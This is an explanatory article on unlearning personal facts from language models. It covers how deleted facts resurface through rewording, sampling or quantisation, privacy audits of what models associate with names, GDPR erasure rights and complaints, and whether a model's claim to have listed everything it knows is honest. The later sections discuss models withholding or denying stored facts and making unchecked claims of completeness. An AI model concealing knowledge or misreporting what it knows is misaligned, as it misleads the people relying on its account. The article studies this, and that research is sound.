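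Suppression can also bring a fact's score to the level expected from a model that was never taught the fact. Yang and Yeung took models that knew all the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the answer tokens. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed all their output-only tests. There is no single level to match, because never-taught models differ among themselves. In a typical model family, retraining a never-taught model shifted the scores of individual facts by up to about 0.9 nats.

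### Asking about a person without using the name

Developers usually write forget sets as direct questions about a named person and test with similar questions. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) instead describes a person through one fact and asks the model to pick another fact about the same person from several options. The wrong options come from people of the same sex, field and generation, so the model can't rule them out on those grounds.

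Without unlearning, leaving out the name makes a question harder. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 77.6% of questions about little-known entertainers when given the name and 56.9% when given only a description. Unlearning targets the name, which is normally the best cue.

Maharjan and Liu trained Qwen3-8B to unlearn 300 questions and answers about Elon Musk. They then tested it with indirect questions, using descriptions that the original model had resolved correctly every time. After NPO, the overlap between the model's direct answers and the reference answers fell from 0.31 to 0.11, but the model still answered 65% of the indirect questions correctly. Its written reasoning named Musk in 92% of cases. The results for gradient ascent and gradient difference are less informative because those methods hardly reduced direct recall (to 0.27 and 0.28).

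The fall from 100% to 65% also overstates how much the model forgot about Musk. NPO lowered its accuracy on similar questions about other people to 76%, which suggests that only about 11 points of the loss were specific to him. In Llama 3 8B, the same methods lowered accuracy to between 35% and 40% on the Musk questions and to between 37% and 52% on the questions about other people, so most of that model's loss was not specific to Musk.

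After unlearning with NPO, Qwen3 never mentioned the deleted names of little-known people in its reasoning, but it still picked the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model still links each person's attributes directly to each other. The model might instead have chosen whichever option seemed most compatible with the description. Testing a model that had never learned about these people would help settle this.

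In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models that read both text and images about 60 invented people, then had them forget five. In a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion weights, one method cut direct recall of the five people's attributes from 98.6% to 44.8% while keeping recall for the others at 93.7%. The model's accuracy at working out answers about the five from relationships and other clues rose from 71.1% to 75.6%, compared with 24.4% before it had learned about anyone. The rise is probably just two more correct answers, since all the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/45, but there was no sign of the decline that a tester would have expected from the direct questions.

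In the version with 8 billion weights, the same method cut the clue-based score to 33.3%, close to the 28.9% of a model that had learned nothing. Recall of the other people's attributes also fell, to 64.0%. Models that forgot the whole person usually lost much of what they knew about everyone else.

A forget set built from a model's own account would have the same weakness as one built from direct questions, because it would omit any facts the model doesn't produce when given only the subject's name.

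### Questions that take several steps

A deleted fact may also survive as a step towards some other answer. A model that no longer gives Varnholt's university might still identify the country where she studied. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of multi-step question on three models and six unlearning methods. They scored forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that a model lost:

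forgetting score = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

A tester who asked only direct questions would rate gradient ascent and NPO as equally successful. Both methods score less than half as well on questions that require reasoning by elimination, and their scores diverge completely on questions that require reasoning backwards. RMU shows almost the opposite pattern. It left most direct answers intact, which is a poor outcome for someone who wanted a fact deleted, but damaged the model's ability to reason by elimination.

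A low forgetting score doesn't always mean that the fact survived. One of Qian and colleagues' examples asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, and many people would guess Europe from the name. Suppose a model answers 80% of such questions correctly before unlearning, and could guess half of those answers without the facts. Removing the facts completely would lower its accuracy to 40%, giving a forgetting score of only 50. Questions that rule out alternatives are especially easy to guess because few candidates remain. A model that was never taught the facts would show how much of the remaining accuracy is guesswork, as with the little-known people in *ShadowBench*.

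Direct questions can also bring deleted facts back if the tester changes how the model answers or what the question emphasises. In Llama 3.1 8B, random sampling recovered 42% of the direct answers suppressed by gradient ascent and 49% of those suppressed by NPO. Zhang and colleagues recovered a good part of the supposedly deleted knowledge by changing only the text of the question. To explain this, they measured which words in a question most influenced the answer. For news facts that survived unlearning, the model relied on much the same words as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for facts it seemed to have forgotten. Unlearning had apparently weakened the link between the question and the fact more than the fact itself.

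Quantisation, which means rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, can bring back facts that unlearning seemed to delete. Developers often quantise models to make them cheaper to run. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, often by less than the rounding step, so the rounded model can be almost identical to a rounded copy of the original. In Qian and colleagues' tests on Llama, quantisation restored 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed, 82% of those that NPO had and 59% of those that RMU had. It restored only 4% for one newer method, but that method also halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. A developer who checks only the full-precision model may therefore release a rounded one that can state the deleted facts again.

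## What can a person find out, and have deleted?

Unlearning requires a forget set, but nobody has a list of what a model has stored about a real person, so anyone who wants such facts deleted first has to find out what they are.

### Ranking the true answer against other people's

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a test for this purpose called WikiMem. It covers 243 kinds of fact from Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. To test whether a model has linked Varnholt with her employer, the tester puts the true company into a sentence about her, then replaces it with each of 100 companies that employ other people, and compares the probability the model assigns to each version.

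Some companies are probable in any sentence about an employer, so Staufer adjusts the scores. The formula uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher for less probable text:

score = [NLL(anyone) − NLL(name)] − average of [NLL(anyone) − NLL(similar name)]

Here "name" stands for the sentence about the real person, and "anyone" for the same sentence about "this person". The similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Staufer set the two brackets to equal weight, so NLL(anyone) cancels out and the score measures only how much more probable an answer is with the real name than with the scrambled ones.

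Suppose a model gives Vienna a 30% probability as the place where Varnholt got her doctorate, and 25% when similar names replace hers. It gives Graz 8% with her name and 1% with the others. Vienna is the more likely answer, but Graz ranks first by how much her name raises the probability, which is eight times for Graz and only 1.2 times for Vienna.

The scrambled names are a weak control. "Enaj" has the same letters as "Jane" but no longer looks like a woman's name, so a model that guesses Jane Doe's sex from her first name would still score well. Real names of the same sex and origin would make a fairer comparison.

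Staufer tested 15 models on the occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship of 200 people with Wikidata entries, half of them well known. A strict count treated a fact as memorised only if the true answer ranked first in all 11 wordings of a sentence. By that count, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about the rest. When one wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every kind of fact. Luck explains little of that rise, because a model that ranked the answers at random would pass at least one of the 11 wordings only about 10% of the time. The looser count seems better for someone who wants to know what a model might output, since a stranger needs only one wording that works.

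### Auditing ordinary people

Commercial chat services don't let testers score sentences they choose, so Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, had models complete answers instead. For each attribute, they gave the model up to five wordings of a sentence about the person, each ending in the first two characters of an answer. Some of these two-character fragments came from the true answer, and 20 were random. The software then ranked the completed answers, mainly by how often the model gave them.

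The researchers first tried this on eight models with 50 attributes, 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models' answers were much more consistent for the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%. Guessing could hardly explain this, since a random guess at a full date is right less than once in 35,000 attempts. For invented names, the models often gave stock answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness.

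Then 303 residents of 19 EU countries tested GPT-4o on their own names, choosing three attributes each. The model's first answer was right 45% of the time, and it reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 attributes. The table shows five of those 11, followed by four on which it did badly.

| Attribute | People who chose it | Answers correct | Had seen or put it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
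| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% | 57% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |

Participants considered only 4% of the answers a violation of their privacy, but 72% of participants wanted developers to erase or correct what models generate about them. In an earlier survey of 155 people, phone number, home address and medical conditions caused the most concern. Few participants in the later study chose to test these. Four tried their phone number and nine a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of them right.

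### A right answer need not be a stored fact

Most of the 11 attributes are easy to guess. A model can infer from the name "Edda Varnholt" that the person is probably a woman who speaks German, without having stored anything about her. The number of people killed is on the list because seven of eight participants got a correct answer, presumably zero. Awards received is on the list because of two correct answers out of three.

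Staufer and Morehouse looked for signs of memory by comparing GPT-4o's accuracy on two groups of attributes. It was 60.8% for attributes that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. This suggests that GPT-4o had learned some facts about individuals, but the two groups also contain different kinds of attributes. Sex or gender makes up about a fifth of the online group. Based on the counts in the paper, leaving it out would lower the two figures to roughly 51% and 31%, and the gap from 29 points to about 20.

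Other comparisons also suggest that the model was guessing. Accuracy was 50.3% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for people who thought it didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common names (50.0%), although a rare name should make someone easier for a model to single out. GPT-4o got most occupations and degrees wrong, which were usually online but hard to guess from a name. These results may look worse than they should because the method often cut answers of several words down to one.

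The researchers argue that simple guessing can't explain why GPT-4o also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. A model that always guessed brown would get every blue-eyed person wrong. But the fragments may have revealed the colour. The random ones always contained at least one vowel, while "blue", "brown" and "green" all start with two consonants, so a blue-eyed participant's fragments would have included "bl" but not "br" or "gr". The audit subtracts the model's answers about "this person" with the same fragments, which should remove some of this advantage. GPT-4o also got handedness right for only one of 17 people, so the fragments don't always help. Giving every participant the opening letters of all the common eye colours would show whether the fragments revealed the answer.

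Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured the effect of such cues on email addresses and phone numbers. They gave three multilingual models the text that came just before an email address in the models' training data, and measured how much of the address already appeared in that text. The best model reproduced about 1% of the addresses. On average, 90% of a reproduced address already appeared in the text, compared with 50% for addresses that were not reproduced. When less than half of an address appeared, the models almost never reproduced it. Many of the phone numbers they reproduced followed text that contained a nearly identical fax number or extension.

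These models are small and old, so newer ones may have memorised more. The test also gives only a minimum for how much a model has memorised, because a model can have memorised an address that would have been easy to guess. If Varnholt's address consists of her first name, her surname and her employer's domain, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model memorised it or guessed it.

Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, accept that nobody can tell from output alone whether a model is remembering, inferring or guessing. Swapping the name would help, as it does with probes. If GPT-4o gave "German" as often for an invented Austrian woman as for Varnholt, its answer about Varnholt would not be evidence of a stored fact.

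The researchers also argue that a claim about a named person can harm that person whether the model remembered it or made it up. That is a good reason to care about guesses, but unlearning can't delete them. A model that had lost every fact about Varnholt could still guess that she speaks German.

### What the law gives a person

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation whether it is processing personal data about them, and obtain that data. Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases, such as when the processing is unlawful or they withdraw the consent it relied on, with exceptions for some public interests. The organisation normally has a month to act on an erasure request, and can extend this by two months.

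These rights are fairly easy to apply to a search engine. The person names a web page, and the company removes the link from results for their name. A language model has no link to remove, and regulators disagree about whether its weights contain personal data.

According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argue that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because the model learns statistical relationships between tokens. On that view, the weights contain no personal data that someone could ask to see or have erased.

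The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in December 2024. It wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A developer has to assess whether anyone could extract personal data from the model by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ between models, so the developer can't settle it just by describing how models work.

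The Hamburg and Danish argument is right that weights contain no readable entry on anyone, but a compressed file has none either and still contains the information a person can extract from it. The comparison is imperfect because unpacking a file returns exactly what went in, while a model mixes facts with inventions and doesn't mark which is which. The Board's approach seems more useful because tests can inform it. Direct questions are surely a likely means of extraction, and Staufer suggests that one successful wording may be enough to make data accessible in the legal sense. Retraining the weights on other facts is a much less likely means, so a fact that only such a relearning test can reveal might be stored in the model and still fall outside the law.

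Staufer and Morehouse recommend that regulators treat a chatbot's consistent output about an identifiable person as personal data, even if it is false. Under their proposal, the right of access would cover data that the person or another source supplied, but not what the model infers. The rights to correction and erasure would extend to inferences in a limited way, and inconsistent guesses would carry no rights. This distinction would be hard to apply because the person making the request sees only the output, which doesn't show whether the model reproduced supplied data or inferred the answer.

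Staufer and Morehouse consulted a data-protection lawyer, who recommended that anyone gathering evidence for a deletion request record the date, the model version, the exact questions and how consistently the answer came up. Deleting a chatbot's saved "memories" of earlier conversations does not replace such a request, because those memories are separate from the model's weights.

### How complaints have fared

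In August 2023, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority after ChatGPT wrote a biography of him that was full of errors. OpenAI refused to correct it, according to CPO Magazine, and the investigation was still open when a similar case began in Austria the following year.

The privacy group noyb filed the Austrian complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. As The Star reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had called correction impossible and had not disclosed what data it was processing about him or where the data came from, so the complaint concerns access as well as accuracy. The wrong birthday was poor evidence that the model had learned a false date, because it could have been guessing, and the man couldn't know which without an answer from OpenAI.

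In 2025, noyb brought a case in Norway over ChatGPT's false claim that a man had committed murder. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the claim and train the model further so that it would not produce similar ones, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

The Italian authority got furthest, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 on several grounds, including that the company had no valid legal basis for training on personal data and had not told people enough about it. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead on a company that operates across borders. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European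 base in February 2024, so the court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland, as other authorities had done with theirs.

The law is therefore unsettled in late 2026. The Board's opinion sets out what developers should assess, but the Rome court did not test it against an actual model. The Irish authority is now responsible for the questions Italy raised, and should also receive the Austrian and Norwegian complaints under the same rule, because noyb filed both after February 2024. Critics have long accused the Irish authority of slow enforcement. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to justify training on personal data. None of this gives people a practical way to get a list of what a model has stored about them.

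### Requests that name the wrong facts

Suppose a developer agrees to delete whatever Varnholt asks it to. She has the model's account, which contains eight of the 16 facts the model has stored about her, and she may add things she knows about herself. Her request could then miss facts the model has stored or include facts it hasn't.

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both mistakes with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They chose 20 authors as the people requesting deletion and used 15 facts about each. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on ten of the 15 facts, and on everything about the other 180 authors. One request covered five of the ten facts the model was trained on, and the other covered the same five plus the five it had never seen. For each request, they ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, which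 makes the listed answers less probable. The table gives the probability of the correct answers.

| Facts | Before unlearning | After a request for half the taught facts | After the same request plus facts never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Taught but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

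In the first run, the facts left out of the request became less probable by almost the same amount as facts about strangers, because gradient ascent damaged the model generally. Beyond that damage, deleting some facts about a person did little to suppress the others, so any stored fact that Varnholt's account omits would probably remain in the model after her request.

Adding facts the model had never learned brought almost no further forgetting of the requested ones, but it did much more damage elsewhere. Kim and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation for a single small training step:

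change in loss on other facts ≈ step size × overlap between the two gradients

A gradient lists how the loss on a set of facts depends on each weight. The overlap between two gradients (their inner product) is large when the same changes to the weights affect both sets of facts. The gradient for facts the model had memorised overlapped little with the gradient for facts about other authors, while the gradient for facts it had never seen overlapped much more. The model had no stored association to weaken for the unseen facts, so training could make those answers less probable only by disturbing weights that the model uses more widely.

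The second request was also twice as long as the first, and the researchers did not test adding the same number of facts that the model had learned, which would have shown how much of the damage came from length alone. Still, the gradients are good evidence that unfamiliar facts do more damage. Anyone making a request therefore has to choose between a short list, which leaves facts in the model, and a list of everything they would like deleted, which may harm the model's answers about other people.

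### Building the request from the model's own account

Kim and colleagues propose letting the model's own answers determine what to delete. Their method, CONFS, doesn't use the training data.

1. Starting from only the person's name, the model gives five accounts of what it knows about them.
2. GPT-4o splits the accounts into single facts without adding any of its own.
3. If a fact introduces something that may have details of its own, the model has to supply one. A book, for example, leads to a question about its year of publication. If the model doesn't know, that line of questioning ends.
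4. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question with a short answer.
5. The model answers every question five more times. A separate classifier estimates how likely each reply is to contradict the original answer, and the software drops the question if the average reaches 0.7.

The process takes about four minutes per person. The researchers checked the results for completeness against the 400 questions and answers they had used to teach the model about 20 authors. The model gave the taught answers an average probability of about 0.99, so it had stored nearly all of them, and the experiment could measure completeness and accuracy directly, which is rare.

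| Stage | Questions in the forget set | Taught facts covered (completeness) | Questions that match a taught fact (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five accounts | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| After asking for details | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| After dropping unstable answers | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Asking for details added only three points of completeness. Dropping unstable answers helped more, because it removed many inventions without losing taught facts. (The slight rise in completeness at that step is probably an effect of the scoring, which compared each taught fact with only its three closest matches.)

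The scoring was strict, and Kim and colleagues call the results conservative. A taught answer often contained several facts, such as an author's full name and birthplace, and it counted as covered only if a single question captured all of them. In more than half of the misses, at least one of the facts appeared in the forget set. Even with partial credit, up to 31% of the taught answers were missing entirely. The model had learned these facts almost perfectly, as questions and answers about a named person, so they should be easier to recall than facts scattered across the web.

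The researchers then made the model unlearn either the list they had taught it or the one built from its accounts. These are the probabilities of the correct answers afterwards.

| Method | Forget set | Facts about the target authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Known list | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Gradient ascent | Model's accounts | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| NPO | Known list | 0.318 | 0.353 |
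| NPO | Model's accounts | 0.443 | 0.681 |
| Gradient difference | Known list | 0.448 | 0.843 |
| Gradient difference | Model's accounts | 0.521 | 0.781 |

With gradient ascent and NPO, unlearning the model's own list caused somewhat less forgetting than unlearning the known list but preserved far more about other people. Those comparisons overstate the advantage of the model's list, because unlearning the known list damaged facts about everyone almost equally. With gradient difference, which also trains the model on material it should keep, the known list did better at both forgetting and preservation. For ten real public figures, CONFS did about as well as an existing method that has the model write texts about the person. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with the older method.

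All these scores measure what the model states, not whether a fact has left the weights.

### What repeated asking can't reach

The third step of CONFS looks for details of facts that the model has already produced. It can find the year a book was published, but it can't find a lawsuit that none of the five accounts mentioned. It will probably also miss facts that the model recalls in only one direction, such as a prize, if asking about the prize produces Varnholt's name but asking about Varnholt doesn't produce the prize. A statistical estimate of unseen facts might warn the developer that some are missing, but the developer needs to know which ones to have the model unlearn them.

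The final check can also discard facts the model has stored. If one of the five replies agrees with the original answer and four clearly contradict it, the average is about 0.8 and the check drops the question. If two agree, the average falls to 0.6 and the question stays. A fact that the model gives correctly once in five attempts would often be left out of the forget set, even though a user could still get it by asking a few times. The check also passes false claims that the model repeats consistently. Kim and colleagues keep these on purpose, because users will see them too. That suits a person facing a false accusation, but deleting claims the model never learned may cause the same wider damage as the overlong requests did.

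The method fails altogether if a model has learned to be cautious about private individuals. If all five accounts are empty, the forget set is empty too, and the developer might conclude that there was nothing to delete.

Varnholt could fill some of these gaps by supplying her own list of facts. The developer has access to token probabilities, so it could rank each fact against plausible alternatives, as in WikiMem, and leave out any that the model doesn't seem to have stored. Her list would cover facts that the model fails to mention, and the model's accounts could still reveal claims about her that she had never heard. But she would have to give the developer every fact on her list, including private ones that the model had never learned.

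## When is an incomplete account dishonest?

A developer who gets five empty accounts of Varnholt and decides there is nothing to delete has assumed that the model knows nothing about her. Accounts that list facts can be misread in the same way, because each one makes a claim about Varnholt, such as that she took her doctorate in Graz, and also a claim that the model knows nothing more about her. The model may state the second claim in a closing line, or imply it by stopping after a request for everything.

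The second claim can be false even if every listed fact is true, and no document about Varnholt could show that it is false. How much a model implies by ending its account there depends on the request. Nobody who asks for a short profile would take ten statements to be everything the model knows. *Beyond Questions*, by contrast, told models in its tests to return an empty list for subjects they didn't know. An empty list was therefore a claim of ignorance, even from a model that had only learned to be cautious about private people.

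### What counts as dishonest

Under a common definition, given in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model is honest if it accurately reports its beliefs and its confidence in them. The paper includes reports about whole areas of knowledge, such as whether a model knows any news from the last 90 days. "That is everything I know about Varnholt" is a report of this kind. The honesty survey by Li, Yang and colleagues sets a similar standard. The ordinary idea of a lie is narrower, since a liar has to assert something they believe to be false.

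Suppose the account leaves out Varnholt's employer and ends with a statement that it is complete. These standards give different verdicts depending on why the employer is missing.

| What happened | Is the closing claim a lie? | Is it an accurate report? | Evidence that would identify the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't recall the employer | No | No | Open and direct questions fail, but a recognition test succeeds |
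| The model could recall it but kept the list short | Possibly | No | A direct question brings it out at once, without any denial |
| The model withheld it | Yes | No | The model denies knowing it when asked, but states it in another setting |
| The model claimed completeness without any check | No | Only by luck | The claim is as common after partial lists as after full ones |

The last case can overlap with the first two. Omissions for brevity are hard to classify because training that favours short answers could end a list without the model detecting that anything is left. A small change of wording would make the first two cases honest, such as adding that something may be missing when the model couldn't retrieve the employer, or labelling a shortened list a selection.

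The lie standard is the hardest to apply because it depends on what the model believes, and Cooney and Africa found that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs. To apply the accuracy standard, a tester needs only the closing claim and one stored fact that the account omits.

Accuracy alone is too weak a standard for the last case, since a model that ends every list by claiming it is complete will sometimes be right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to is accurate but not grounded. To check whether claims of completeness are grounded, a tester could teach a model facts about invented people, then show it either its full list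 of facts about one person or half of that list. If the model called both lists complete equally often, its claims would not help a reader distinguish a full list from a partial one.

### Concealment, failed recall or habit

Developers train models to decline some requests, so it is reasonable to suspect that a missing fact is one the model has learned not to mention. The censored Chinese models support this suspicion, since they deny facts they state under other techniques and can often identify their own false answers. Lindsey also notes that models sometimes claim to lack knowledge they have.

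The reason to suspect failed recall is that it is common. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, and nobody had a reason to hide most of those. Suppose a model withholds an employer's name for 5% of people and fails to recall it for 30% of the rest. It would then be withholding only about 15% of the missing names. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence of concealment, unless developers are known to restrict the subject.

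A third view is that the closing claim doesn't report anything. Training has made it a likely way for an assistant to end a list, much as "yours sincerely" is a likely way to end a letter. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this view in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They gave 206 open models a questionnaire of 48 statements about themselves. Half described warmth, enjoyment and meaning, and half described distress, personal flaws and other things that assistants learn not to claim. The sample included 67 pairs of the same model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

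That training raised agreement with the warm statements in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its effect on the other half varied by developer and model. In one Qwen3.5 model, agreement fell from 0.47 to 0.08. The trained model's agreement was still 0.37 higher when it answered as a typical person instead of as itself, so it could produce the statements but no longer applied them to itself. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that self-reports mainly reveal response policies shaped by training.

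Part of the difference within each pair may come from the format, because the untrained models could answer only with numbers on the scale, while the trained ones replied in a chat. The questionnaire also asked about experiences and character rather than stored facts. The results show that training can change what a model states about itself, but a statement such as "I know nothing more about her" might still depend on what the model has stored.

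### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

If the closing claim is only a habit, another model should be able to predict it just as well. Researchers have used such comparisons to test for privileged access, a model's ability to report things about itself that an outsider couldn't work out.

In an early version of this test, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts to predict the first model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched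 the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

The models had this advantage only on simple tasks. They couldn't predict how long their own responses would be, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own answer by simulating it internally, which works for a single word but not for a long text. To judge whether an account is complete, a model would have to simulate its answers to questions nobody has asked.

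In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made a harder comparison without specially training the models. They measured what 21 open models knew about grammar in two ways, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and by asking it which sentence was better. If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start.

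Once Song and colleagues allowed for how similar two models were, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than another model's. A model's replies and probabilities also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of around 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the models did well on both kinds of test. They seem to have answered questions about grammar from what they had learned about grammar, rather than from the probabilities they would use in writing.

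A model might likewise answer "Do you know anything else about Varnholt?" from what it has learned about how much assistants tend to know about obscure chemists. But models learn much the same grammar and can store different obscure facts, so privileged access could reveal more about facts than about grammar. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own internal states had a small advantage in predicting its factual answers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits a signal produced by memory lookup. However, they used a probe to detect that signal and didn't test whether the model could put it into words.

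### Noticing a planted thought

Lindsey tested whether a model's statements depend on its internal states by changing those states directly. The method, concept injection, adds the activity pattern for a concept such as "dust" to the model's internal states while the model answers whether it notices an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the concept's name and identified the concept correctly.

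Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. Injection didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. When the model was asked only about unusual experiences, with no explanation of the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed anything.

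If claims about stored facts worked the same way, a model's admission that it knew more would be far more informative than its denial. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of the injections, denies the rest, and never reports one that didn't happen. A report would then make an injection certain, but a denial would lower its probability only from 50% to 44%.

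*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests why denials carry so little information. In the open models it examined, some internal features produce "no" by default, and others suppress those features when they detect an injection. Models that have not yet had assistant training lack this circuit. A "no" may therefore mean just that nothing overrode the default. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model may suppress such a signal in its answers while traces of it remain in the output probabilities. Nobody in these experiments asked about stored facts, so it is still a guess that "I know nothing more" is a default of the same kind.

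Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models in such experiments were monitoring their internal states. A model could report an injected thought by detecting only that something is unusual. To distinguish this from monitoring, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a topic, without manipulating its internal states directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had detected real injections without raising false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly chose neither.

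Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test closer to factual knowledge, in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had asked models to predict how strongly their internal states favoured a remembered fact, such as the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B sorted 46% of the cases correctly into three groups by the strength of the remembered fact. A simple classifier that saw only the two names involved, such as France and Rome, sorted 50% correctly, perhaps because the names show how famous the subject is. A model could likewise judge how much it knows about Varnholt from how rare her name is, without checking for any particular fact.

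*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. One negative result it cites is that models predict their own temperature setting no better than they predict other models' settings. Judging whether a list is complete is harder for a model than most of these tasks, so it seems safest to treat a claim of completeness as unfounded until a test shows otherwise. If an unfounded claim is false, it still fails the accuracy standard, but it isn't evidence that the model lied.

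### Judging beforehand whether it knows

A model's choices may show that it can tell what it knows, even if its statements about itself are poor. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes a game that tests this. The model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on and beat its earlier score on the full set.

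Eight of 11 models gained more than chance would explain on multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning. Only two did so on factual questions with short written answers, which are closer to what an account requires. Several more models succeeded when the researchers turned the factual questions into multiple choice, and performance fell when they removed the options from the science questions. Having the right answer among the options evidently helps a model judge whether it knows that answer, but a model writing an account has no options.

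The gain in score understates how well the models could tell what they knew, because some passed on too many questions or too few. A second measure is the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had got that question right before. This was above zero for most models on all four sets of questions, with a highest value of 0.32. For a model that knew half the answers and chose to answer half the questions, a correlation of 0.32 would mean its choices matched its knowledge about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the correlation may come from surface cues, such as the length of the question. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger and newer ones tended to do better, so current models may score higher.

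Binder and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to predict whether their own answers would be correct. In several, this ability carried over to unfamiliar questions. In one, researchers also compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about each other, and the results were mixed but generally favoured self-prediction.

A model that judged every question perfectly might still not detect that its account left out Varnholt's employer, because it would first have to generate a question about the employer.

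### Training a model to admit more

Training a model to admit faults can make it disclose more, but its admissions may be inaccurate. Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B honesty training that included examples of confession, and the model then disclosed many censored facts, although training on ordinary instructions also helped. In a separate test, the same model's confessions were worse than chance at indicating which of its answers were false.

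Lindsey's results show a similar trade-off. Some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part in the injection experiment, and versions trained to avoid refusals detected more injected thoughts. But several of those versions also reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Similarly, a model trained to give fuller answers about Varnholt could start including her employer but also add a medal she never won.

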